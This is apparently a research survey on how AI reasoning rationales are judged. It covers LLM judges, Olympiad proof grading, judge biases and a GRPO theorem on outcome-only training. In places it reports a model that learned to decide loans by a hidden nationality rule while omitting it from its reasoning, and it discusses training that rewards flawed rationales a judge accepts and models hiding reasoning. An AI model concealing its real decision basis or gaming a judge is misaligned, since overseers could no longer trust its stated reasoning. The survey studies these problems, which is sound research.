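score = 5 (if the order is right) + (2/N) × issues mentioned + (3/N) × issues decided correctly

Suppose there are four issues. A response gets 5 points for predicting the right order, 1.5 for mentioning three of the issues and 1.5 for deciding two of them correctly, for a total of 8. A response with the right order and no relevant reasoning still gets 5, so rating the rationale alone requires looking at the other two terms separately.

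Lee and colleagues had two groups of licensed lawyers rate responses to 44 cases and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The lawyer groups agreed with each other at 0.87. Agreement between lawyers and the GPT and Gemini judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.74, around the usual minimum of 0.67. For a small judge, Gemma-3-4B, it was only 0.20. These values are for the total score, half of which depends on the order, so agreement about the reasoning alone may be lower. An issue-by-issue comparison with the lawyers showed that one of the Gemini judges was too lenient, because it accepted legal concepts that only resembled the right one.

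The team also asked judge models for a single score from 0 to 10, giving them the full court judgment for reference and descriptions of what a 0, 3, 7 and 10 mean. The models agreed with each other less on this score than on the issue-by-issue one. So dividing the task into small questions made the result depend less on the choice of judge model, although it took more computation.

For the n² + n problem, a rubric could include "gives an argument that applies to every n". The flawed solution would fail that item, and a reader could see why. A rubric that asked only for correct calculations and the right conclusion would miss the gap. One that required the factorization n(n + 1) would be too narrow, because there is another good proof. If n is even, n² and n are both even, and if n is odd, both are odd, so their sum is always even. LEGIT is too narrow in the same way, because a response gets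 no credit for a sound legal argument that the court did not discuss.

### Comparing two responses

A judge can read two responses to the same question and choose the better one instead of giving a score. If one response always comes from the same baseline model, another model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. In an experiment in *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026), GPT-4.1 chose between responses from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to questions from Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended tasks. It chose the better response, which isn't always the one with the sounder rationale.

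Pairwise judging avoids having to decide whether a solution deserves 60 or 70 points, but the result depends on the baseline. The n² + n solution should lose to either of the proofs above, but it would probably beat a response that tested only n = 1, which doesn't prove the claim either. A rise in win rate after training therefore doesn't show that the rationales have become sound. Judges can also favour longer responses. They can favour responses in a particular position too, so evaluators need to try each pair in both orders.

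### Scoring the structure of an argument

Kim and Yang's own method, TRACE, uses no judge model. It is based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments, in which data support a claim through a warrant, the reasoning that connects them. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier expresses uncertainty, and a rebuttal states an exception. Kim and Yang added two labels from the psychology of self-monitoring: "monitoring" for sentences where the model checks its progress, and "evaluation" for sentences where it assesses its reasoning.

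A small network gives each sentence one or more of the eight labels, or none. Fixed rules then produce the score:

TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

V is the average quality of the sentences' labels. A sentence gets 1 if its labels match a combination on an approved list, such as a claim alone or data with a warrant, and less if they match only partly. "It is probably even" is a claim with a qualifier and gets 0.5. A sentence that is only monitoring gets 0. C depends on the order of the labels:

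C = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

Moving from data to a claim is a good transition, and following one expression of doubt with another is a bad one. Other transitions are neutral.

The n² + n solution has three sentences labelled as data and one labelled as a claim. All four labels are on the approved list, so V is 1. Two of the three transitions are neutral and the last is good, so C = ½ × (1/3 + 1) = 0.67. The TRACE score is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.90. Kim and Yang's average scores for seven models on 39 benchmarks were all below 0.78.

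A valid proof might have four sentences: "Let me check whether this always holds", the factorization, the fact about consecutive numbers, and the conclusion. If the network labels them as monitoring, data, backing and claim, V is 0.75 and C is 0.83, so the score is 0.775. The valid proof scores lower than the flawed solution because it contains a sentence of self-checking. TRACE cannot detect the gap in step 4 of the flawed solution, because its rules cover what kind of sentence follows another but not whether the second follows logically from the first.

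Kim and Yang acknowledge that the method does not assess correctness. A chemistry rationale based on a false premise about how fast oxygen reacts in acid reached the wrong answer but scored 0.86, while a hesitant but correct psychiatric diagnosis scored 0.42.

The main evidence presented for TRACE is a correlation of 0.741 between its scores and accuracy, calculated from each model's averages on each benchmark. Among individual responses, correct answers scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher on average than wrong ones, depending on the field. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the response with the higher TRACE score 64% of the time in maths, 56% in coding and 50% in creative writing, the last being no better than chance.

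Both headline results are also somewhat inflated. Kim and Yang tried many lists of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy. They chose the weight of 0.7 partly for its performance on the same two tests. Accuracy depends only on answers, so even an untuned correlation with it would not show that TRACE can recognize a flawed positive.

### Entailment and probability

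A cross-encoder is a network that reads two texts together and estimates whether the first implies the second, so it can test whether a step follows from earlier ones. Researchers train cross-encoders on pairs of ordinary sentences, or on correct rationales into which a language model has inserted errors. If steps 1 to 3 each give an example and step 4 states a general rule, a good cross-encoder should rate step 4 as not implied. One trained on everyday sentences may be less reliable on algebra.

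Lee and Hockenmaier also describe scores that depend on how much a rationale helps to predict the answer. One model predicts the answer from the question alone, and another also sees the rationale. The score is the difference in log probability:

score = log P(answer | question, rationale) − log P(answer | question)

If the three examples raise the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.9, the score is log₂(0.9/0.6), or about 0.58 bits. The flawed solution gets credit because the score measures how much the examples raise the probability of the right answer, not whether the reasoning is valid.

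### Formal checking

For some problems, a program can check the steps exactly. Puduppully and colleagues' checker could do this because the quantities in a simple word problem form a graph in which each depends on others in a known way. Lee and Hockenmaier caution that the approach may not extend to commonsense questions or more complex mathematics, which have no straightforward graph to compare with.

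More advanced mathematics requires a proof checker such as Lean. A person or a model translates the statement and its proof into Lean's formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every line follows by a permitted rule. Lean can confirm steps 1 to 3 by calculation. It would reject step 4, because no rule leads from three cases to all of them. One extra line would repair the proof:

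(n + 1)² + (n + 1) = (n² + n) + 2(n + 1)

The right-hand side adds an even number to n² + n. So if n² + n is even for one value of n, it is even for the next, and by step 1 it is even for n = 1.

The weak point is the translation, because a model that translates the flawed solution might add the missing line itself. Lean would then accept a better proof than the one in the rationale. The gap can also go unnoticed if a team uses an automatic prover to check whether step 4 follows from steps 1 to 3. Step 4 is a theorem of arithmetic, so it follows from any premises, and the prover can find its own proof. To catch the gap, the team has to limit how much the prover may work out between steps, which brings back the question of how much a writer should have to spell out.

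## How far can a judge model's ratings be trusted?

Formal checking is impractical for most rationales, so most studies depend on a judge model, and their results are only as reliable as its ratings. The best tests of judges come from competition mathematics, where experts grade complete proofs from 0 to 7 and researchers can compare a judge's grades with the experts' grades.

### Grading Olympiad proofs

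In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested judge models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They started from correct solutions and inserted subtle errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, each of which should lower the grade by a certain number of points. Two human annotators graded the resulting 48 proofs. They agreed exactly on 58% and were within one point of each other on 85%.

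The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. Agreement between the two annotators was 0.76. In educational testing, 0.70 is one accepted minimum for automatic scoring. No judge model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53.

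Most of the judges examined in detail were too generous. Given the reference and marking scheme, and with a majority vote over 16 attempts, Kimi K2.5 graded proofs 2.15 points too high on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.81 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.38. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded them 0.62 points too low. A single attempt by Kimi was 2.24 points too high, so voting hardly helped, since it reduces random error but cannot remove a bias that every attempt shares.

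Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each of the eight possible grades and then rate the arguments, which raised Gemini's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63, but Kimi's only from 0.28 to 0.35. With 48 proofs of six problems, small differences between judges are weak evidence that one is better. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than the errors models make.

### Passing and failing proofs

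A study of rationales often needs only a yes-or-no verdict. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested such verdicts on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with human grades. The judge models received a reference solution and a general grading rubric, but not the problem's marking scheme. A grade of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

On a random sample of 200 proofs, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdict 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It cost about a hundredth as much as Opus. But the humans failed 71.5% of the proofs, so a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with them 71.5% of the time.

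Separating the two kinds of error is more informative. Human experts passed 341 of the 1,000 proofs and failed 659. The percentages below follow from the precision and recall that Grayzel reports for three cheap judges and two ways of combining them.

| Judge | Share of sound proofs passed | Share of flawed proofs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81% | 90% |
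| Majority of the three | 91% | 84% |
| Pass only if all three agree | 78% | 93% |

Gemma passed 183 proofs that the experts had failed, 36% of all the proofs it passed, even though it looks excellent in the first column. Requiring all three judges to agree cut the 183 to 45 but also rejected more sound proofs.

Some of these errors are disagreements about what should count as a pass. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round a mostly correct proof down to 1 or up to a pass. Of those 45 proofs, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. Grayzel also had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its decision typically depended on a single technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

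A judge's error rates also vary with the material. Grayzel ran the same judges with the same prompt on 435 proofs from another collection, ProofBench. Gemma passed 85% of the sound proofs and caught 92% of the flawed ones, and it went from the worst of the three judges to the best. DeepSeek went from best to worst because it passed only 61% of the sound proofs. The problems, the models that wrote the proofs and the human graders all differed between the two collections, so the cause is unclear. But a study cannot safely assume that a judge's error rates on one benchmark will hold for the study's own rationales.

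### A panel of three judges

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team behind MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, used a panel of three judge models to grade proofs from the 2026 USAMO. Gemini 3.1 Pro first rewrote each proof in a standard format without changing its mathematics. Then GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded it with a marking scheme, and could run code to check calculations. If their grades were close, the panel took the lowest, because in the team's experience judge models are too generous. Otherwise, each judge read all three evaluations and graded again, and the panel took the lowest revised grade.

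The team then reviewed every solution by hand. The table shows each model's total as a percentage of the available points.

| Who graded the proofs | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 95.2 | 74.4 | 47.0 |
| Panel | 95.2 | 73.8 | 46.4 |
| Gemini alone | 95.2 | 85.7 | 66.1 |
| Claude alone | 95.8 | 80.4 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8 | 74.4 | 47.0 |

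As judges, Gemini and Claude overrated the weakest set of proofs the most. GPT-5.4 led Claude by about 48 points in the human grades but by 29 in Gemini's. Gemini overrated Claude's proofs more than its own, so simple favouritism does not explain this.

The panel's totals are within one point of the human reviewers' totals, but the human review was not independent of the judges. To save time, the reviewers read the judges' explanations. For the two geometry problems, which often involved pages of algebra, they assumed that the judges had together found every relevant issue. The reviewers could easily have missed an error that all three judges missed.

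### Why ProofRank rejected smaller judges

A judge can agree with experts fairly often and still be unsuitable for comparing models. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) built ProofRank, a benchmark that compares the style of correct proofs, so they needed an affordable way to remove incorrect ones. They tried GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4.1 Fast and OPC-R1-8B, a small model trained to check proofs. Each was either too inaccurate or significantly biased towards certain models' proofs.

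Grayzel's good results for GPT-OSS-120B are consistent with this, because the judges had reference solutions, and overall agreement can be high even when a judge favours one model's proofs. If a judge favours the way a model writes after training, that model's ratings will rise even if its reasoning is no better.

Petrov and colleagues switched to problems with known final answers, which made the judge's task easier. GPT-OSS-120B first compared the final answer with the known one, then checked that each step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. This two-part check agreed with GPT-5.4 on 183 of 200 solutions. The team examined the other 17 and decided that GPT-OSS-120B had been right on four, which gives it an accuracy of 93.5%. OPC-R1-8B reached 71.5% on the same solutions.

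The true accuracy may be lower than 93.5%, because the calculation counts a verdict as correct whenever the two models agreed on it. In 10 of the 13 errors that the team found, the check accepted a solution that left out an important step. A judge with this weakness will tend to miss miracle steps and inductive overgeneralizations.

The judges in all these studies are older than the best models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which led MathArena's rankings in October. Newer models may judge better as well as solve more problems.

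### What references and marking schemes add

With a reference solution, the judge doesn't have to solve the problem itself. A marking scheme also lists how many points each part of the argument is worth. For example, one USAMO problem in Ospanov and colleagues' set requires a proof about the digits of nᵏ written in base 2n, and its marking scheme gives one point for an initial formula that expresses each digit. Without the scheme, a judge that finds an error in this formula still has to determine how much the error matters.

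In Ospanov and colleagues' tests with majority voting, giving judges both the reference solution and the marking scheme raised kappa by 0.06 on average. But some smaller judges, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed less with the humans when given this material. The team found that these models often could not follow the reference solution and made up claims instead.

References may help cheap judges become as accurate as expensive ones. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges without references were about 10% less accurate than the strongest models. In Grayzel's tests, the gap disappeared when the judges had references.

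A bad marking scheme can also introduce errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the schemes for MathArena's panel from several reference solutions, but some drafts did not allow even minor variations on a valid approach. Dekoninck and colleagues rewrote most of them by hand. Even then, small phrasing problems often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human grades.

Comparing final answers is much easier than rating reasoning. On another MathArena benchmark, a judge model that only had to decide whether two answers were mathematically equivalent agreed with the correct label on 99.65% of responses. That figure doesn't measure how well a judge rates reasoning. Many training problems come with a stored answer but no worked solution or marking scheme, so a judge rating rationales for those problems has less reference material than the best-equipped judges in these tests.

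### How a long rationale can sway a judge

A rationale can influence a judge model even when the judge is only assessing whether the answer is right. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Judge models then decided whether each answer was correct, first from the answer alone and then with the rationale included.

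When Qwen3-8B itself was the judge, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from about 50% to 86% once it could read the rationales. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 29% to 8%, so it evidently used the rationales to find mistakes. But it also rejected far more of the correct answers, 44% with the rationales compared with 9% without them.

Every judge, including the stronger ones, passed more answers after reading rationales written by DeepSeek-V3.1. Tu and colleagues suspect that its rationales look plausible and well organized even when the answer is wrong.

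To find out what the judges were reacting to, the team added four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of each rationale. The answers stayed the same, but Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. Adding the statements at the end instead lowered the pass rates less, to 86.0% and 39.2%.

When all four opening statements were false, Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell further, to 47.6%, while GPT-4o's was 23.4%, slightly higher than with the true statements. So the interruption had a large effect on both judges, but the effect of false information was inconsistent. The judges were supposed to assess the answer, yet the smoothness of the text changed their verdicts. Marking down irrelevant sentences would have been right for a judge asked to rate coherence.

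The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first. A judge that works through the problem may be harder to sway, so these effects may not be as large in current judges.

### Can a judge assess reasoning if it cannot settle the answer?

Tu and colleagues argue that if a model cannot tell whether an answer is correct, it is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably. Checking a rationale usually means verifying several facts and the logical links between them, which is harder than checking one answer.

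The argument is convincing when a judge approves a rationale. A judge that has verified every step from the question to the answer has also verified the answer. If it cannot determine whether the answer is right, it must have left at least one step unverified, and its approval is partly a guess.

A weak judge's rejections may deserve more trust than its approvals. A judge can detect that "4 × 3 = 14" is wrong without solving the rest of the problem. The reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained on answer labels also agreed more often with human labels for steps than with the answer labels themselves.

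Giving the judge the correct answer does not solve the problem, because a judge that has the answer may overlook a gap in the argument. A study could instead have the judge attempt each question, then report the judge's error rates separately for the questions it solved and those it did not.

### How judge errors distort a before-and-after comparison

Suppose that a share p of a model's rationales are sound. The judge passes a share Se of the sound ones and catches a share Sp of the flawed ones. Statisticians call these the test's sensitivity and specificity. The judge's overall pass rate, q, is then

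q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The first term is the sound rationales that pass, and the second is the flawed ones that slip through. Rearranging the equation gives the true share:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Gemma's results on IMO-GradingBench show how much a judge can inflate the pass rate. With Se at 0.95, Sp at 0.72 and p at 0.341, the formula gives a pass rate of about 0.51, although only about a third of the proofs are sound.

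In a hypothetical comparison, a judge passes 60% of a model's rationales before training and 66% after.

| | Pass rate q | Se | Sp | True share sound p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| After training, if the judge's error rates stay the same | 0.66 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| After training, if the judge catches fewer flaws | 0.66 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.52 |

If the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured improvement is smaller than the true one. The change in q is Se + Sp − 1 times the change in p, here 0.6 times, so a true rise of 10 points appears as a rise of 6.

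But training may also make the text more fluent, so that flaws are harder to notice. If Sp fell from 0.7 to 0.6, the same pass rate would mean that the share of sound rationales rose by only two points. At an Sp of 0.58 the share would not have risen at all, and at 0.55 it would have fallen to 0.47 even though the judge's pass rate went up.

If training makes rationales shorter and the judge starts to reject sound ones for leaving out obvious steps, Se falls and the ratings may instead hide a real improvement. None of the five studies above measured a judge's error rates on the same model before and after reinforcement learning, but the changes Grayzel found between two benchmarks were larger than the drop in this illustration. The risk is greater if the judge's rating is also the training reward, because training then directly favours flawed rationales that the judge accepts.

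### What a study should report

A study that compares rationales before and after training needs human ratings of a sample from both stages. The raters should see the two sets mixed, without knowing which model wrote a rationale or how the judge model rated it. The organizers of the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer competition did something similar for MathArena when they sent the official jury a set of AI-written solutions without telling the graders where it came from.

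The sample has to include rationales the judge failed as well as those it passed, or the study cannot show how many sound ones the judge rejected. At least two people should rate each rationale, and the study should report how often they agreed, because the reliability of the human labels limits what anyone can learn about the judge.

The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose the judge catches 70% of 50 flawed rationales. The 95% confidence interval for Sp is about 0.57 to 0.83. If the pass rate is 0.60 and Se is 0.9, the true share of sound rationales could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.59. With 500 flawed rationales, that range narrows to 0.46 to 0.53.

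Using several judges from different developers helps to show whether a result depends on one judge's preferences, if the study reports each judge's verdicts separately as well as any combined verdict. Agreement among the judges does not prove them right, because they can share a weakness, as Tu and colleagues' judges did with DeepSeek's rationales. Repeated runs also matter, because a judge's verdicts can change between runs. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the human verdicts varied between 83% and 88% over four runs on the same 200 proofs.

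Finally, the study should estimate Se and Sp separately for rationales written before and after training, and report the corrected shares next to the raw pass rates. If it has human ratings from only one stage, it can at least report how far Sp would have to fall for the improvement to disappear. In the illustration, a fall from 0.70 to 0.58 would be enough.

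## Why might rewarding only answers improve reasoning, and when should it fail?

Checking only the answer is also a crude test of the rationale, because a sound rationale usually leads to the right answer and a flawed one is less likely to. Wen and colleagues formalised this idea by proving that, under certain assumptions, GRPO training makes correct rationales more common even though the reward depends only on the answer.

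### The theorem

The theorem is about a single training question and uses three probabilities:

- p is the chance that the model writes a correct rationale.
- α is the chance of a right answer after a correct rationale.
- β is the chance of a right answer after an incorrect rationale.

Wen and colleagues call a rationale correct if it contains the necessary and accurate logic leading to the right answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean reward is just the chance of a right answer:

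μ = pα + (1 − p)β

Responses with a correct rationale earn α on average. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which leaves

α − μ = α − pα − (1 − p)β = (1 − p)(α − β)

For responses with an incorrect rationale, the same subtraction gives β − μ = −p(α − β). GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. Because every reward is 0 or 1, σ² = μ(1 − μ) in a large group. The expected advantages are therefore

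correct rationale: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect rationale: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, correct rationales have a positive advantage on average and incorrect ones a negative advantage. Wen and colleagues conclude that p rises with each update.

The proof assumes a large group with at least one right and one wrong answer, but its most important assumption is that α > β. Wen and colleagues call this the Logic Prior and base it on the belief that a pretrained model already has strong knowledge and logic. The difference α − β also appeared in the correction for judge errors. If we treat the answer check as a judge of rationales, its sensitivity (Se) is α and its specificity (Sp) is 1 − β, so α − β equals Se + Sp − 1.

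### Three values of β

In the table, p is 0.3, α is 0.9 and only β changes. The last column is the share of right answers that have a correct rationale, pα/μ.

| β | Mean reward μ | Advantage, correct rationale | Advantage, incorrect rationale | Correct rationales among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.410 | +1.00 | −0.43 | 65.9% |
| 0.88 | 0.886 | +0.04 | −0.02 | 30.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.935 | −0.14 | +0.06 | 28.9% |

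All the numbers are hypothetical. The rows for 0.88 and 0.95 also apply the theorem to a case Wen and colleagues do not analyse, in which the model can recall answers without reasoning.

At β = 0.2, the answer is hard to reach without good reasoning. Training moves the model towards the responses it rewards, and 65.9% of those have a correct rationale, compared with 30% of all responses. The signal would be stronger if correct rationales always led to right answers and incorrect ones never did. The advantages would then be +1.53 for correct rationales and −0.65 for incorrect ones, the same as if a perfect judge had graded the rationales. Wen and colleagues describe this as an ideal that real pretraining doesn't reach.

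At β = 0.88, the model nearly always answers correctly whatever rationale it writes first, as it might on a contaminated problem. The rewarded responses are then almost a random sample of all responses, so training barely changes how many rationales are correct.

At β = 0.95 the signs reverse, and training favours incorrect rationales. This can happen if a model that reasons correctly miscopies its result in the last line, a slip that a model recalling the answer avoids. It could also happen if the reference answer is wrong, because the checker would reject a correct derivation and accept a memorized copy of the mistake. But if a correct rationale always led to an accepted answer, α would be 1 and β could not exceed it. Recall therefore seems more likely to remove the pressure towards sound reasoning than to reverse it.

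### Will the gap between α and β last?

A small gap might not matter if training went on long enough. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly the same formula for answer checkers that make mistakes, such as unit tests that miss a bug and pass a faulty program. In place of α and β, it uses the shares of correct and incorrect solutions that the checker passes. In its model, accuracy climbs towards 100% if the checker passes a larger share of the correct solutions than of the incorrect ones, and falls towards zero if the reverse is true. If the two shares are equal, accuracy has no tendency to change.

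They tested the prediction by using deliberately corrupted rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the difference between the two shares was positive and fell when it was negative.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise in the checker slows learning without changing where it ends, as long as α − β stays positive. In their equation, the speed of learning at a given p is proportional to (α − β)/σ, which is 1.42 at β = 0.2 and 0.06 at β = 0.88. If this held for rationales, the model would learn about 23 times more slowly when it could recall the answer, but its rationales would still eventually become correct.

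That conclusion depends on α staying above β, and Rad and colleagues note that a checker's error rates may drift as the model changes. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen, arguing that better reasoning raises α while training lowers β by removing spurious correlations and false knowledge.

However, outcome-only training also raises β. Among responses with an incorrect rationale, it reinforces those with the right answer and discourages those with a wrong one. The model can therefore learn to answer a training question correctly after bad reasoning, for example by memorizing the answer over many passes through the data.

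Wen and colleagues' training run suggests that this happens on some questions. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly nearly every time, but their judge accepted a median of about 70% of the rationales behind those right answers. If every answer to a question is right and 30% of the rationales are incorrect, β for that question is 1. The judge may have wrongly rejected some sound rationales, so the true share of incorrect ones is uncertain.

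### Questions that give no signal

Training on a question stops once every answer in its group is right, even if the rationales are still poor. Wen and colleagues recognize that answer rewards alone may then be unable to correct the remaining flaws.

A high β also brings this point closer. The chance that all eight responses in a group are right is μ⁸, which, with the values in the table, is less than 0.1% at β = 0.2 but 38% at β = 0.88. When the model can recall the answer, more than a third of groups would carry no signal, and the rest would carry a weak one.

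Training can also fail on very hard questions. In Rad and colleagues' model, a kind of solution that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because training can only reinforce what the model samples. Language models give almost any text some probability, but a very small probability has much the same effect. If the model writes a correct rationale once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 responses has about a 0.16% chance of containing one. In the other groups, any response that gets a positive advantage has reached the right answer by luck.

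### Which flaws should survive?

The theorem is about averages, so training can still reinforce individual responses that reach the right answer through a flawed rationale, even when α is well above β. At β = 0.2, every response with a right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.41)/0.49, or +1.20, whatever its rationale. Incorrect rationales have a negative average advantage only because four out of five lead to a wrong answer, which has an advantage of −0.83.

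The same calculation works for each kind of flaw. If rationales with a particular flaw reach the right answer with probability b, their expected advantage is

(b − μ)/σ

Training makes the flaw more common while b is above the mean reward, μ, and less common once μ rises above b. Suppose a shortcut works half the time (b = 0.5) on a question where μ is 0.41. Its expected advantage is +0.18, so training would encourage the shortcut at first and discourage it only after μ passed 0.5.

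Rewarding only answers should therefore affect Mang and colleagues' categories of flawed positive differently. A varied training set should soon discourage striking out shared digits. Forgetting to check that x isn't zero rarely changes the answer, so b is close to α and the flaw should become more common along with good reasoning. Generalizing from three cases gives the right answer whenever the general claim is true, and many exercises ask students to establish true claims.

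If this is right, outcome-only training should remove mistakes that spoil the answer but leave many gaps in justification.

### New questions and bad starting points

A model could improve its rationales on every training question without reasoning any better elsewhere. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only to the questions used in training and doesn't guarantee generalization, so they rely on experiments for that. The proof also treats each question separately. In a real network all questions share the same parameters, so an update that improves the rationales for one question can improve or worsen those for another.

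Wen and colleagues also expect problems when pretraining has left biases and falsehoods in the base model. Some of these may appear in rationales that still reach the right answer, and GRPO would then reinforce them. Wen and colleagues suspect that this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rationales were hard to read and mixed languages. They propose fine-tuning the base model on well-reasoned examples before reinforcement learning, which should give it better values of p, α and β.

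DeepSeek-AI found that R1-Zero's training method worked poorly on a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, but that distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's responses, worked well. Wen and colleagues apply the same explanation here. They suggest that the small model had worse starting values, so reinforcement learning settled on a poor solution, while distillation taught it correct rationales directly.

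These explanations are conjectures. The explanation for mixed languages also fits the theorem poorly, because a rationale that switches between English and Chinese can still be correct. R1-Zero's reward gave no credit for readable text, which may be enough to explain why its text was hard to read.

### Vestigial reasoning

GRPO credits all the tokens in a response equally, so it also reinforces useless sentences. The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* hypothesizes that, as a result, much of a trained model's rationale may be left over from earlier in training, when it happened to accompany reward, and may no longer help the model reach its answer.

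The main example is *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a simple hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide by nationality but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning.

Under the hypothesis, this happens because the model approves some Canadians by chance early in training and gives other reasons, such as a good income. Training reinforces both the approvals and the reasons. Later, the model learns to recognize Canadian applicants without writing anything about nationality. The old reasons remain because neither mentioning nationality nor leaving out the remarks about income would increase the reward.

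If so, the trained model should be able to decide without a rationale. Arditi tested this by forcing it to give its recommendation immediately. Agreement with the hidden rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% when the prompt asked only for a recommendation. Arditi concludes that the model could largely decide without its rationale and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

The result gives weaker support than that suggests. The error rate rose from 0.5% to at least 18.7%, but random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the rationale may still have been helping on many applications.

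Arditi and colleagues also varied the hidden rule. A base model that discusses income will tend to decide correctly if the rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income, because that rule is sensible, but wrongly if the rule is to approve only applicants with a negative net income. Across the rules they tried, training tended to increase mentions of an attribute if using it was correlated with correct decisions before training, and to reduce them if using it was correlated with wrong ones. This fits the idea that training reinforces whatever text accompanies reward, although it doesn't show that the text has become useless.

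Fully vestigial reasoning would undermine the theorem's main assumption. If the answer no longer depends on the rationale, a right answer is equally likely after a correct rationale and an incorrect one, so α equals β. On average, the reward would then neither favour nor discourage sound rationales. A model that had already learned to write sound rationales might keep writing them, or their quality might drift.

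The post's author admits that parts of the argument could be significantly wrong. One reader replied that a length penalty would probably remove most of the useless text. The author agreed, but noted that it is technically a form of process supervision and warned that it could encourage the model to hide its reasoning in fewer words.

Researchers may soon be able to test such explanations more directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Most arguments about this have so far been qualitative.

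## Does mathematical reasoning become sounder during outcome-only training?

Wen and colleagues' theorem predicts that outcome-only training makes sound rationales more common on the training questions. Researchers have tested this mostly in mathematics, and the main experiments grew out of a dispute about Pass@K.

### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions that had received outcome-only training. The main comparison used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, with the trained versions trained on GSM8K and MATH problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts (K) rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark.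 On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at K = 128.

The same pattern appeared within a single training run. Pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while Pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write, but also makes it lose the ability to write some others. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, although this test covered only two problems.

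The base models' wins at large K could come from lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues checked some by hand. For each model, they took the hardest questions it could still answer, with an accuracy above zero but below 5%, and read the rationales behind the right answers. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 questions had at least one correct rationale, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Luck therefore explains few of the base model's successes on GSM8K, but six AIME questions are too few to show whether the same is true for hard problems.

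### Counting only right answers with a correct rationale

Wen and colleagues replied that base models often guess the answers to hard questions when those answers are simple. They introduced CoT-Pass@K to remove the guesses. If D of the G sampled responses have both a right answer and a rationale judged correct, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K of the other G − D responses) / (ways to choose K of all G)

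In the 16/64 example, two of eight responses reached 1/4, but one did so by striking out the sixes. D is therefore 1, and CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − 35/70 = 0.50, compared with a Pass@4 of 0.79.

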